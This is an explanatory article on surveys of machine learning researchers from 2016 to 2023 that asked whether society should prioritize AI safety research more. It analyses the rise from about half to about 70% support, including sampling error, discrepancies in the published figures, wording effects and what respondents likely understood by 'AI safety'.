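# Growth in AI researchers' support for prioritizing AI safety research since 2016

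## The surveys and the question they asked

In 2016, about half of the AI researchers who answered a survey question about AI safety research said that society should prioritize it more than it did at the time. By 2023, the share was about 70%. The respondents had recently published papers at leading machine learning venues. AI safety research usually means work on keeping AI systems from doing harm, whether they malfunction, are misused, or pursue goals their designers never intended. It includes checking whether a self-driving car still recognizes pedestrians in fog and studying whether far more capable systems would stay under human control.

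### Who asked, and whom

Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, writes in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She worked on the first round with researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Yale's political science department, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, two of that paper's five authors, ran a separate survey in 2019 with colleagues at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania. They also asked about the priority of AI safety, but in different words, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers.

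The survey teams overlap, and so does their funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, helped fund the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys. This invites suspicion. Grace replies that a lot of the money raised for the ESPAI goes to paying respondents for taking part, and that these payments are meant to make the sample less biased.

The invitations went to authors at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS at the time of the first survey) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Machine learning researchers publish mostly at peer-reviewed conferences, and these two are among the most prestigious. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues: ICLR, a third top conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics; and JMLR, the field's leading journal. The organizers searched for authors' email addresses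 and wrote to people individually. An "AI researcher" in these surveys is therefore someone who recently had a paper accepted, whether a doctoral student with a first publication or a professor. In 2016 the median respondent reported a career of six years. The surveys mostly exclude engineers who build products and rarely publish.

Most of the ESPAI consists of forecasts, especially of when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers' familiarity with the technology makes their guesses worth having, but concede that these researchers are not experts in forecasting. The question about safety research instead concerns how society should direct its effort. Machine learning authors have only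 partial authority on this. They know what the field works on and how its systems fail, but have no special standing to weigh safety research against everything else a society might want.

Zhang and Dafoe's team also cared about the answers because researchers can act on their views. The team compares the field to the scientific communities that helped set norms for nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals. Within AI, it cites Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project on which Google had a contract. About 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and the company decided not to renew the contract.

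### The priority question

The ESPAI's question, called the priority question from here on, begins "How much should society prioritize AI safety research" and then fixes the comparison: "relative to how much it is currently prioritized?" Respondents choose one of five answers:

- much less
- less
- about the same
- more
- much more

The question appears below a definition of AI safety research and a few examples. The "support share" is the percentage of those answering who chose "more" or "much more".

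The scale runs from less to more, so it measures whether researchers want safety research prioritized more or less than it is now, not how important they think it is. A researcher who believes that safety research is vital and already gets the attention it deserves should answer "about the same", while one who considers it a minor topic that gets almost no attention could honestly answer "more".

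Readers of the results sometimes overlook the respondents who did not want safety research prioritized more. Time's short profile *Katja Grace* sums up the 2023 survey by saying that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". But in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 22% of those who answered the priority question chose "about the same" and 8% chose "less" or "much less", leaving a large majority of about 70% who wanted it prioritized more.

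### Four surveys, seven years

The trend is based on the four surveys in the table. The 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and those for the other years come from the publications already named.

| Survey | Dates | Organizers | People invited | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 ESPAI | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | AI Impacts, Oxford, Yale | 1,634 | 352 |
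| 2019 survey | 16 September to 13 October 2019 | Oxford, Cornell, Pennsylvania | 3,030 | 524 |
| 2022 ESPAI | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts | about 4,271 | 738 |
| 2023 ESPAI | October 2023 | AI Impacts, with researchers at Bonn and Oxford | 20,066 | 2,778 |

The numbers of people invited are not quite comparable. The 3,030 invited in 2019 include people who had taken part in 2016. In 2022, AI Impacts randomly divided the two conferences' authors between its own survey and another group's, so the 4,271 it invited were only some of those authors. In 2023, 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses did not work. In each survey, between 15% and 21% of the people invited replied.

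Not everyone who took the ESPAI saw the priority question. Grace's team had more questions than a busy researcher would answer, so each person received a random selection. Grace and colleagues count 167 answers to the priority question in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. Because the selection was random, these smaller groups should resemble the full set of respondents, but the 2016 and 2022 figures are less precise than the headline sample sizes suggest.

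AI Impacts ran the ESPAI for a fourth time in 2024.

### What a series of surveys can show

The ESPAI is a *repeated cross-section*, meaning that its organizers ask a new sample of people the same question each time, much as a polling firm might call a thousand new voters every month. This method can show that a group's opinion has changed, but not that any member changed their mind.

That requires a *panel*, a survey that returns to the same people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2019 team wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, heard back from 84, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The panel and the cross-section gave different pictures of how forecasts had changed. Newly contacted researchers gave machines an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2060, close to the 2058 that the 2016 respondents had given for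 the slightly more demanding HLMI. The 49 returning researchers, asked about HLMI, had moved from 2062 to 2076. The cross-section alone would suggest that nothing had happened, while the panel alone would suggest that researchers had grown more doubtful. Neither conclusion deserves much confidence, since with only 49 people the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

A *split-sample experiment* measures how a question's wording affects the answers. The organizers assign different wordings at random, so any systematic gap between the groups must come from the wording. In 2023, half of the respondents to the HLMI question gave the probability that HLMI would exist within a fixed number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until it reached a fixed probability. Both versions ask for the same forecast, yet the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing was 34 years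 away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. Professional familiarity with probability evidently does little to prevent this effect, and wording alone could produce a twofold difference between surveys that phrase the question differently.

*Non-response bias* arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to respond than their unworried colleagues, the survey will overstate support. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that people with strong views may be more likely to reply, and had left the survey's subject out of the invitation for that reason. A bias that inflates every year's figure by the same amount does not change the measured rise in support, so non-response could create a false rise only if the bias grew over time.

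*Replacement* is change in a group's average opinion that comes from people joining and leaving. If three opponents of a new road retire from a town council and three supporters take their seats, the council's average opinion of the road shifts even though no one has changed their mind.

### Three ways to get from half to 70%

The share of researchers who support prioritizing safety research could have risen because the same people changed their minds, because different people answered, or because respondents came to understand the question differently. All three may have contributed, and repeated cross-sectional surveys alone cannot show how much each did.

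Most readers who hear that support among AI researchers has grown will assume that researchers changed their minds. If that is the main reason for the growth, people who answered "about the same" in 2016 should answer "more" a few years later, and a panel survey that asked them the priority question twice would show the change. Related opinions, such as how likely researchers think a very bad outcome is, should also shift somewhat, although a person can come to favour more safety research for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

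The rise in support could plausibly come from different people answering, rather than from people changing their minds, because the field is so young. Half of the 2016 respondents had careers of six years or less, and seven years passed between the first and last of the four surveys. AI Impacts wrote to more than two and a half times as many NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2022 as the organizers had in 2016, even after giving up part of the list to another survey. Suppose that nobody who was in the field in 2016 changed their mind, and that those who stayed remained evenly split. If newcomers made up 80% of the authors in 2023, the overall share would reach 70% if 75% of the newcomers wanted more safety research. If newcomers made up only half, 90% of them would have to want it, which is harder to believe. How much of the rise newcomers can explain therefore depends heavily on how fast the field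 turned over.

The respondents could also have changed without such turnover in the field. The organizers might have invited a different part of the field, as they deliberately did in 2023 by going from two venues to six, or people with particular views might have become more likely to reply. Either would raise the share of support in the survey even if opinion among researchers overall did not change.

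The change in the question is clearest in 2019, when the team rewrote it. Zhang and colleagues report 68% support that year and describe this as significant growth since 2016, but add that different definitions may explain it. The ESPAI kept its wording almost constant, so changes in wording are less of a concern there, though respondents can still understand the same words differently in different years. By October 2023, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters had warned about AI, and governments were beginning to discuss regulation. A researcher reading "AI safety research" that month may have pictured different work, done by different people, than a researcher reading it in the spring of 2016. The phrase "currently prioritized" also refers to a different time in each survey. Split-sample experiments can measure how much a given change of wording matters among people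 answering in the same year, but they cannot show what respondents had in mind in 2016.

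## The trend in the repeated surveys, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts and its collaborators asked researchers the priority question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, in almost the same words each time. The table shows the distribution of answers, with two columns for 2016 because the organizers have published two slightly different sets of figures for that year.

| Answer | 2016, as published in 2017 | 2016, as restated in 2022 | 2022 | 2023 |
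| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much less | 5% | 5% | 2% | – |
| Less | 6% | 8% | 9% | – |
| *Much less and less together* | *11%* | *13%* | *11%* | *8%* |
| About the same | 41% | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 35% | about 37% |
| Much more | 12% | 14% | 33% | about 33% |
| Support share | 47% or 48% | 49% | 68% or 69% | 70% |
| Number of answers | – | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

The first column comes from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, the next two from the results page that AI Impacts published in 2022, and the numbers of answers from the October 2025 journal version of the 2023 study by Grace and colleagues. That version shows the five-way split for 2023 only as a bar chart, so the "more" figure in the last column is calculated. AI Impacts reported in 2024 that a third of respondents had asked for "much more", and subtracting that third from the 70% who chose either "more"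 or "much more" leaves about 37% for "more".

### Where the answers moved

Nearly all of the change between 2016 and 2022 was in two of the five answers. "About the same" fell 18 points and "much more" rose 19. The share choosing "more" was 35% in both years, and the share wanting less safety research went from 13% to 11% (or was 11% in both years, using the figures published in 2017). The rise in support therefore came mostly from a drop in the share of researchers content with the existing level of safety research, rather than in the small minority who wanted less.

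The table doesn't show how individual researchers changed their views, because different people answered in each year. The totals would be the same if 18 of every 100 researchers moved from "about the same" to "much more", or if 18 moved from "about the same" to "more" while another 18 moved from "more" to "much more". The second explanation seems more plausible, but the totals are consistent with both. They are also consistent with hardly anyone changing their view and newcomers to the field holding stronger views.

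The support share counts "more" and "much more" as the same answer, so it doesn't show how far supporters shifted toward "much more". Fewer than three in ten supporters chose that answer in 2016, compared with almost half in 2022 and a similar proportion in 2023. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it highlighted that the share of respondents asking for "much more" had more than doubled since 2016. Scoring the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", as Zhang and colleagues did for their own version of the question, gives an average of about 0.45 in 2016 and about 0.9 in 2022. The average answer therefore moved from about halfway between "about the same" and "more" to nearly "more".

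The median answer also changed, from "about the same" in 2016 to "more" in 2022 and 2023, but this overstates the shift. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. If two or three of the 167 respondents in 2016 had answered "more" instead, the median would have been "more" in all three surveys. The support share is a better guide because it doesn't depend only on the middle respondent's answer.

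### Why 2016 has two sets of figures

Sources differ on whether the share of researchers who wanted AI safety research prioritized more in 2016 was 47%, 48% or 49%. Zhang and colleagues compared the 47% figure with their own result in 2019. That figure is the sum of the 35% and 12% in the table at the back of Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper. The main text of the same paper gives 48%, and it puts the share wanting less at 12%, although the 5% and 6% in the table add up to 11%. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a longer write-up of the same survey, reports that "nearly half" wanted more and 11% wanted less. In 2022 AI Impacts restated the whole distribution, which brought the share wanting more to 49%, and the 2025 journal version keeps that figure.

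Rounding can explain the gap between 47% and 48%. For example, if the exact shares were 35.4% and 12.3%, they would round to 35% and 12%, which add up to 47%, but their exact sum of 47.7% would round to 48%.

Rounding can't explain the restatement, because the same answers always round to the same percentages. "About the same" went from 41% to 38%, so the underlying data must have changed.

The treatment of people who skipped the question doesn't seem to explain the change from the 2017 percentages. If those percentages had counted the skippers in the total, the five answers would add up to well under 100%, and removing the skippers later would have raised all five. But the 2017 figures add up to 99%, and "about the same" fell. A recoding of the answers, such as a mix-up between two labels, should have moved a large block of people from one answer to another. The actual changes were smaller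 and more scattered. "Less" and "much more" each gained two points and "about the same" lost three, which in a group of 167 is a handful of people per answer.

The likeliest explanation is that the two analyses covered slightly different sets of respondents. No division of 167 people among the five answers reproduces both the table and the text of the 2017 paper. A division of 147 people does, and adding 20 more can then produce every percentage in the restated version. This shows only that the explanation is possible, and other numbers might work as well. But it does seem to have been unclear exactly which responses belonged in the 2016 dataset. The 2017 paper gives 352 respondents in one place and 406 in another. In a footnote to a different question, AI Impacts mentions that a few people in an initial round may have seen other wording, and leaves those answers out. The team has also revised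 other results. Grace and colleagues explain that changes to code and data cleaning moved the 2022 forecast for HLMI from 2059 to 2060. AI Impacts has published the new figures for the priority question without an explanation.

The 2022 support share has a similar but smaller discrepancy. AI Impacts originally reported 69%, and the journal version reports 68%. A single respondent could account for the difference, because out of 263 answers, 181 supporters round to 69% and 180 round to 68%.

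The choice of figures has little effect on the trend. Support rose by between 19 and 22 points from 2016 to 2022, depending on which are used. The calculations below use 49% for 2016, which is the most recent figure and gives the smaller rise. Secondhand accounts can be much less accurate. *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, a short brief for a general audience from America's New Majority Project, gives the rise from 2016 to 2023 as 31 points, when the correct figure is 21.

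### How much could be chance

The 167 people who answered in 2016 were a sample, and another 167 from the same field would have given somewhat different answers. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 samples. For a share *p* among *n* people, the interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

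In 2016, *p* was 82/167, or 0.491. The square root comes to 0.0387, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. The same calculation for each year gives:

| Year | Chose "more" or "much more" | Support share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 82 of 167 | 49.1% | 41.5% to 56.7% |
| 2022 | 181 of 263 | 68.8% | 63.2% to 74.4% |
| 2023 | 930 of 1,329 | 70.0% | 67.5% to 72.4% |

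(The head counts are worked back from rounded percentages, so they may be off by a person or two in the first two years and by a few more in 2023.)

The standard error of the difference between two years is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors (the square roots in the formula). For 2016 and 2022 this is √(0.0387² + 0.0286²) = 0.0481, which gives a margin of 9.4 points. Support rose by 19.7 points, with an interval from about 10 to 29. If opinion had not changed, a difference this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 20,000 repetitions of the two surveys.

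Sampling chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the rise, but the size of the rise is much less certain. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate increase of 10 points over six years to a very large one of 29. Using the much larger 2023 survey as the endpoint narrows the range only slightly, to between 13 and 29 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of answers in 2016, so later surveys cannot remove it.

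The same method gives an interval of 9 to 27 points for the fall in "about the same" answers from 2016 to 2022, and 11 to 27 points for the rise in "much more" answers. The interval for the share wanting less safety research runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 5, so there is no good evidence that this share changed.

The formula assumes that respondents' answers are independent. Researchers who share a lab or write papers together probably share some opinions too, which would make the true intervals wider. But the margin of error on the 2016 to 2022 rise would have to more than double before the interval reached zero. The 430 answers from the two years would then carry no more information than about 100 independent ones, which seems unlikely given that the respondents are scattered across dozens of countries. Non-response bias is a bigger worry, because the intervals account only for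 chance.

### No visible jump after ChatGPT

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August. The next day, Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that support for AI safety research had risen from 49% to 69%. ChatGPT did not cause the increase, because OpenAI launched it almost four months later.

The next survey opened in October 2023, after what Grace and colleagues call "an eventful year". ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude had come out, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had each published an open letter. Even so, the share of respondents who wanted safety research prioritized more rose only from 69% to 70%, and the share choosing "much more" stayed at about a third.

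The one-point difference between these samples is well within sampling error. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 7, and if opinion had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear about seven times in ten. Grace and colleagues write that support increased "only slightly since 2022", which is true of the two percentages but suggests a small real increase that the data can't confirm. The caption to the corresponding chart in the January 2024 preprint is more accurate in stating that developments since 2022 had "not substantially changed" the proportion.

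Support appeared to have room to rise, since three in ten respondents still did not want safety research prioritized more and two thirds had not chosen the strongest answer. Researchers were also paying some attention to the news, since the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier over the same fourteen months.

Still, opinion in the field may have shifted even though the two percentages were flat. Support grew by a little over 3 points a year on average from 2016 to 2022. At that pace, it would have gained nearly 4 more points by October 2023, which is well inside the interval. Even a true increase of 6 points would have had only an even chance of being statistically significant, mostly because just 263 people answered in 2022. AI Impacts also added four publication venues in 2023 and showed half of the respondents an extra example of safety research, and in principle either change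 could have hidden a small movement. The surveys do rule out a second increase as large as the first. If the events of 2023 raised support among researchers, they raised it by a few points at most, unless one of those changes masked a larger effect.

### What three surveys can establish

The 2022 and 2023 surveys both found that about 70% of respondents supported prioritizing AI safety research. The 263 people who answered in 2022 could have been unusually keen on safety research by chance, but the 2023 survey had five times as many answers, so the figure is reliable, at least for the kind of researcher who replies to surveys.

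The 2016 figure can't be checked against a neighboring survey, because AI Impacts ran no ESPAI in 2015 or 2017. The whole rise is therefore measured from one group of 167 people. Of these, 82 chose "more" or "much more", and 115 would have had to do so to match the 2022 share. That gap of 33 people is too large for chance to explain. But if the people who replied in 2016 were unusual, or read the question differently from later respondents, the estimate of the rise would be distorted, and the later surveys would not show it.

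Three surveys also provide little evidence about when opinion changed. Six years separate the first two, and the results would look the same if support had climbed steadily, jumped in 2017, or stayed at half until 2021 and then risen sharply. The average of 3 points a year is the total change divided by the number of years, and support may not have grown by 3 points in any single year. Continuing at that rate from 2023, support would reach 100% by about 2033, so the average is also a bad basis for a forecast.

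The timing matters because different dates suggest different causes. A jump in 2017 would point to something in the early years of the deep learning boom, while a jump in 2021 would make large language models such as GPT-3 a possible cause. The only survey within the gap, from 2019, found 68% support, but its organizers had rewritten the definition of AI safety research. Taken at face value, the 68% would place almost the entire rise in the first three years, before GPT-3 existed, with support level from then on.

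## What the question counted as AI safety research, and compared with what

Everyone who answered the priority question in 2016 and 2022 saw the same wording, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and its 2022 questionnaire, so an edit to the text can't explain the rise between those two surveys. But respondents can still interpret the question differently, because its definition of AI safety research is very broad and they have to compare the priority they want with a current level that they must estimate for themselves.

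### A broad definition

The definition of AI safety research covers any AI-related research that mainly aims to minimize the potential risks of AI systems, beyond what capability research already achieves, rather than to improve the systems' capabilities. For example, training a program to miss fewer tumors in medical scans makes patients safer, but it is capability research because it makes the program better at its job. Getting the program to alert a doctor whenever a scan looks unlike anything in its training data is safety research.

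Many real cases are harder to classify because people can disagree about the research's main aim. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes how to train an AI system by having people repeatedly choose the better of two behaviors. Part of the motivation was safety, since people often can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do. By the end of 2022 OpenAI had used a later version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. This training made the model less likely to cause harm and far more useful. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether more work of this kind is safety research.

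Four examples follow the definition:

- Making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, in order to make AI systems safer and more robust. Such work might reveal that a program for spotting skin cancer is reacting to the ruler that doctors place next to suspicious moles.
- Research on long-term existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future.
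- AI-specific formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system always meets some requirement, for instance that collision-avoidance software never steers an aircraft toward another one.
- Policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI, such as how a health service could give poorer patients access to AI diagnosis.

Hardly anyone could work on all four examples. A specialist in formal verification may never think about human extinction, and economists and lawyers would do most of the policy research. Only one example mentions existential risk, and none mentions alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, which many researchers now consider the core of the field. The list only gives examples of what safety research "might include", so respondents could also count work such as deepfake detection or protection against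 hackers.

The mixture would have looked less odd in 2016. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The accompanying research agenda, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, covered economics and law as well as formal verification and the control of highly capable systems. The survey's examples look like a short version of that agenda, whether or not the organizers had it in mind.

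The last example still fits poorly with the definition. Minimizing risks and maximizing benefits are different aims, and a government could pursue either while neglecting the other. Counting a missed benefit as a risk would reconcile them, but then almost any research on AI policy would qualify. A researcher who thinks AI is perfectly safe but that hospitals are too slow to adopt it could answer "more" because of this example. The example may therefore make the support share somewhat higher than it would be under a stricter definition. It is less likely to explain the rise, because all three surveys included it. Even with the example, about half of the 2016 respondents did not ask for more.

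### Three people who answer "more"

Three researchers with different concerns could all answer that society should prioritize AI safety research, as the survey defines it, "more". One fears that AI systems much smarter than people will escape human control and cause human extinction. Another thinks this is science fiction, but works with warehouse robots and knows how often they fail when the lighting changes. The third has no complaints about the technology but worries that governments will let a few companies keep the profits. Despite giving the same answer, they might oppose funding each other's research.

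Real researchers' worries cover a similar range. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about half of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The next highest were the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control of populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). The two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals ranked lower. Research to prevent any of the eleven could count as AI safety research under the survey's definition.

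The support share therefore doesn't show how many researchers favor any one kind of safety research. Suppose that 70 of every 100 respondents answer "more" or "much more". All 70 might want more of everything on the list. Or 20 might be thinking only of existential risk, 30 only of reliability and 20 only of policy, in which case no single agenda has majority support. Respondents with mixed views also have to give one overall answer. A researcher who wants twice as much formal verification and no existential risk research might answer "more", "about the same" or "less", depending on which view feels more important at the time.

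The same problem affects comparisons over time. Support could have grown because reliability failures became more familiar, because more researchers came to fear extinction, or both, and the totals would look the same.

The organizers have not always taken this into account in their summaries. AI Impacts listed the answers in its write-up of the 2016 results as evidence of broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". That description fits the first imaginary researcher but not the other two. The same paragraph also cites answers to a question about a specific argument for AI risk, which are better evidence for the claim. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues described the result more precisely, as a view about research on minimizing the risks of AI. But they listed it under the statement that society should prioritize such research, even though fewer than half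 of respondents had asked for more of it.

### What respondents had in mind

While developing the survey, AI Impacts asked test respondents to talk aloud about what they thought the questions meant and how they were working out their answers. This can reveal misreadings that the answers alone would not show. For example, if a respondent hears "AI safety" and starts talking about computer viruses, the organizers learn that they need a clearer definition.

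Grace and colleagues report that the original questions also came out of a series of interviews with machine learning researchers. For 2023, they mention test interviews with researchers and students only for new questions. It is therefore unclear whether anyone tested the priority question again after 2016, though the meaning of its key phrase might have changed since then.

The organizers have published very little of what they heard. The most informative remark concerns two forecasts, one for HLMI, which covers all *tasks*, and one for the automation of all *occupations*. Respondents put the second date more than sixty years after the first, although the two events should be nearly the same. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that their experience with question testing suggested possible reasons for the gap. Respondents may have assumed that occupations involve physical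 work and tasks do not, or they may have been predicting when employers would adopt the technology, even though the questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". This remark is missing from the corresponding passage of the journal version.

The write-ups contain no comparable finding for the priority question. The tasks and occupations example is still a reason for caution, because it suggests that some researchers may answer according to their own idea of a question even when the instructions rule that idea out. A busy person who sees "AI safety research" at the top of a page may well skip the definition and answer from the phrase alone.

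Respondents' comments would help show how they interpreted the question. The 2016 survey included two optional comment boxes under the priority question, one for how people had interpreted it and one for the considerations behind their answer. According to the settings in the AI Impacts printout, each box appeared to respondents whose random number fell within a particular range of ten numbers. If the numbers ran evenly from 1 to 100, about 17 of the 167 people who answered in 2016 saw the box about interpretation, and some will have left it empty. The 2022 questionnaire has the same two boxes. None of the write-ups summarizes the comments, and there may have been too few to reveal much.

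The order of the questions may also have influenced how people read the phrase. Before the priority question, the questionnaires ask about machines that outperform humans at everything, then about a possible explosion in technological progress, and then about the long-run effects on humanity, with "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome. After several pages of such questions, a respondent is more likely to associate safety research with superhuman machines than with warehouse robots. The order was the same in 2016 and 2022, so it probably affected both years similarly.

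In 2023, however, half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, according to AI Impacts. Those people reached the priority question, whose wording had hardly changed, with a wider range of dangers fresh in their minds. AI Impacts chose them at random, so comparing their answers with everyone else's would show whether rating those risks first affected how they answered.

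### How the phrase "AI safety" changed

Outside the survey, people used "AI safety" differently in 2023 than in 2016. In June 2016, a week before the first survey closed, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. Their running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster. They argued that researchers could study such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and set aside fairness, privacy and economic effects as separate topics. They were partly trying to change how their colleagues saw the subject, since many machine learning researchers in 2016 associated worries about AI with philosophers and futurists, if they had encountered the phrase "AI safety" at all.

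By 2021, AI safety research looked more like an ordinary branch of machine learning than it had in 2016. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, divides the field into making models robust, monitoring them, aligning them with human values, and reducing hazards in the wider systems around them. Under that definition, a researcher who worked on image classifiers could count their own specialty as safety research.

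By October 2023 the phrase "AI safety" had spread far beyond research. AI companies used it broadly, for anything a product might do wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released in March 2023, lists safety challenges ranging from invented facts and hateful content to weapons and economic disruption. In politics the phrase often meant something much narrower. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 was a single sentence about the risk of extinction. That September, the British government focused the scope of its AI Safety Summit on misuse and loss of control, and left problems such as bias largely to other forums. The survey's organizers, Grace and colleagues, also followed popular usage, calling the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause "AI safety letters".

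A change in what researchers took the phrase "AI safety research" to mean could have changed their answers without changing their view of the work. Someone who took it to mean speculation about killer robots in 2016 might have answered "about the same". If they had come to think of it as robustness testing by 2022, they might have answered "more", while wanting as much of each as before. The narrower political meaning could have lowered measured support by putting off people who found talk of extinction exaggerated.

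The definition should limit these effects for anyone who reads it, since it stayed the same throughout (though in 2023 half of the respondents saw a fifth example, on bias). But it is so broad that respondents will naturally think of the kinds of research they have heard about. Later surveys found that many knew little about the field's own concepts, which would make them rely more on popular usage. How much this contributed to the rise is unknown. Nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT, so AI safety's slower change from a fringe topic to a recognized branch of machine learning is a likelier contributor than the publicity of 2023.

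### More than now, but instead of what?

In the other half of the question, respondents compare the priority they think safety research should have with the priority it has now. Giving something priority usually means putting it ahead of something else, but the question doesn't specify what. Respondents can want more safety research, more capability research and more cancer research without choosing between them, which makes "more" an easy answer for anyone who thinks well of safety research.

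Another ESPAI question does ask respondents to compare. They read an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals could cause great harm while doing what it was told. They then rate how valuable it is to work on this problem today "compared to other problems in AI". AI Impacts reports that in 2022, 27% said it was more or much more valuable and 40% said it was less or much less valuable, though 58% had called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

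The two questions seem to have gone to different respondents, but the groups are comparable because they were selected at random. If 69% of researchers wanted more safety research and only 27% rated Russell's problem above other problems in AI, then at least 42% (69 minus 27) wanted more safety research without rating his problem above the rest. At least 9% wanted more safety research while considering his problem less valuable than others, because the 69% and the 40% who held those views add up to 109%. These are rough figures from modest samples.

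Many supporters probably had other kinds of safety research in mind, although this doesn't prove it. The two questions describe different work and compare it with different things, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from each difference. But wanting more safety research than there is now is a much weaker commitment than putting the alignment problem first.

### The public as a thermostat

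Political scientists have long dealt with the same kind of question. American pollsters regularly ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defense, schools or health. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien proposed a simple model of the answers:

R = P\* − P

P\* is the level of policy a person wants, P is the level in place, and R is the relative preference the pollster observes. When R is positive, the person wants more. A thermostat works similarly, turning on the heat only while the room is colder than the set temperature. Wlezien found this pattern in opinion on defense and several social programs, where support for more spending tended to fall after spending rose. People can only react to changes they notice, so in a survey P is best understood as the level they believe is in place.

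The priority question also measures R. Suppose a researcher believes that 1 in every 100 people in AI research works on safety and thinks 2 should. The table shows how different changes would affect their answer.

| Situation | Perceived level (P) | Desired level (P\*) | Gap (R) | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1 | 2 | +1 | More |
| Both levels double | 2 | 4 | +2 | More |
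| Only the perceived level doubles | 2 | 2 | 0 | About the same |
| Only the desired level doubles | 1 | 4 | +3 | More, perhaps much more |

In the second row, the researcher wants twice as much safety research as before but still answers in the same direction, and perhaps with the same strength. The gap between the desired and perceived levels has grown from 1 to 2, which might lead some people to switch to "much more". But the desired level is still twice the perceived level, so someone who thinks in proportions would have no reason to change their answer.

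Safety research grew from 2016 to 2022. If researchers noticed this and their desired level had stayed the same, fewer of them should have asked for more. Instead, the share content with the current level fell sharply. Under the model, if researchers did notice the growth, their desired level must have risen faster than the research itself, and the support share understates how much it rose.

But researchers may have believed that the priority of safety research was falling. Priority is relative, and capability research was also growing very quickly. Someone who wanted 2 in every 100 researchers to work on safety might have been satisfied in 2016. If they later came to believe that the boom had reduced the share to 1 in 100, they would switch to "more", even though the share they wanted hadn't changed. The published answers can't show whether support rose for this reason or because researchers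 wanted safety to have a higher priority than before.

The support share barely moved after 2022, and this plateau is just as ambiguous. The arrival of ChatGPT may have left researchers' views on safety research unchanged. But they also had reasons to think that society was giving safety more priority. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce that came to focus on AI safety, and OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superhuman AI. If researchers' desired level of safety research rose in proportion to the priority they thought it was getting, they would have wanted considerably more of it in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022, but the support share would have stayed flat.

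The thermostat can explain only so much, because it changes the answers only of people who are fairly close to satisfied. A researcher who believes that 1 in 100 researchers works on safety and wants 10 in 100 will still ask for more if the number rises to 2. If most supporters were that far from satisfied, a moderate increase in safety work would hardly change the share who support prioritizing it more, and the plateau could occur without a hidden rise in the desired level. It is also unclear how closely researchers follow the amount of safety work outside their own specialty. Asking what share of AI research goes to safety now, and what share should, would measure P and P\* separately, but the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires included neither question.

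## Experiments on the wording of the question

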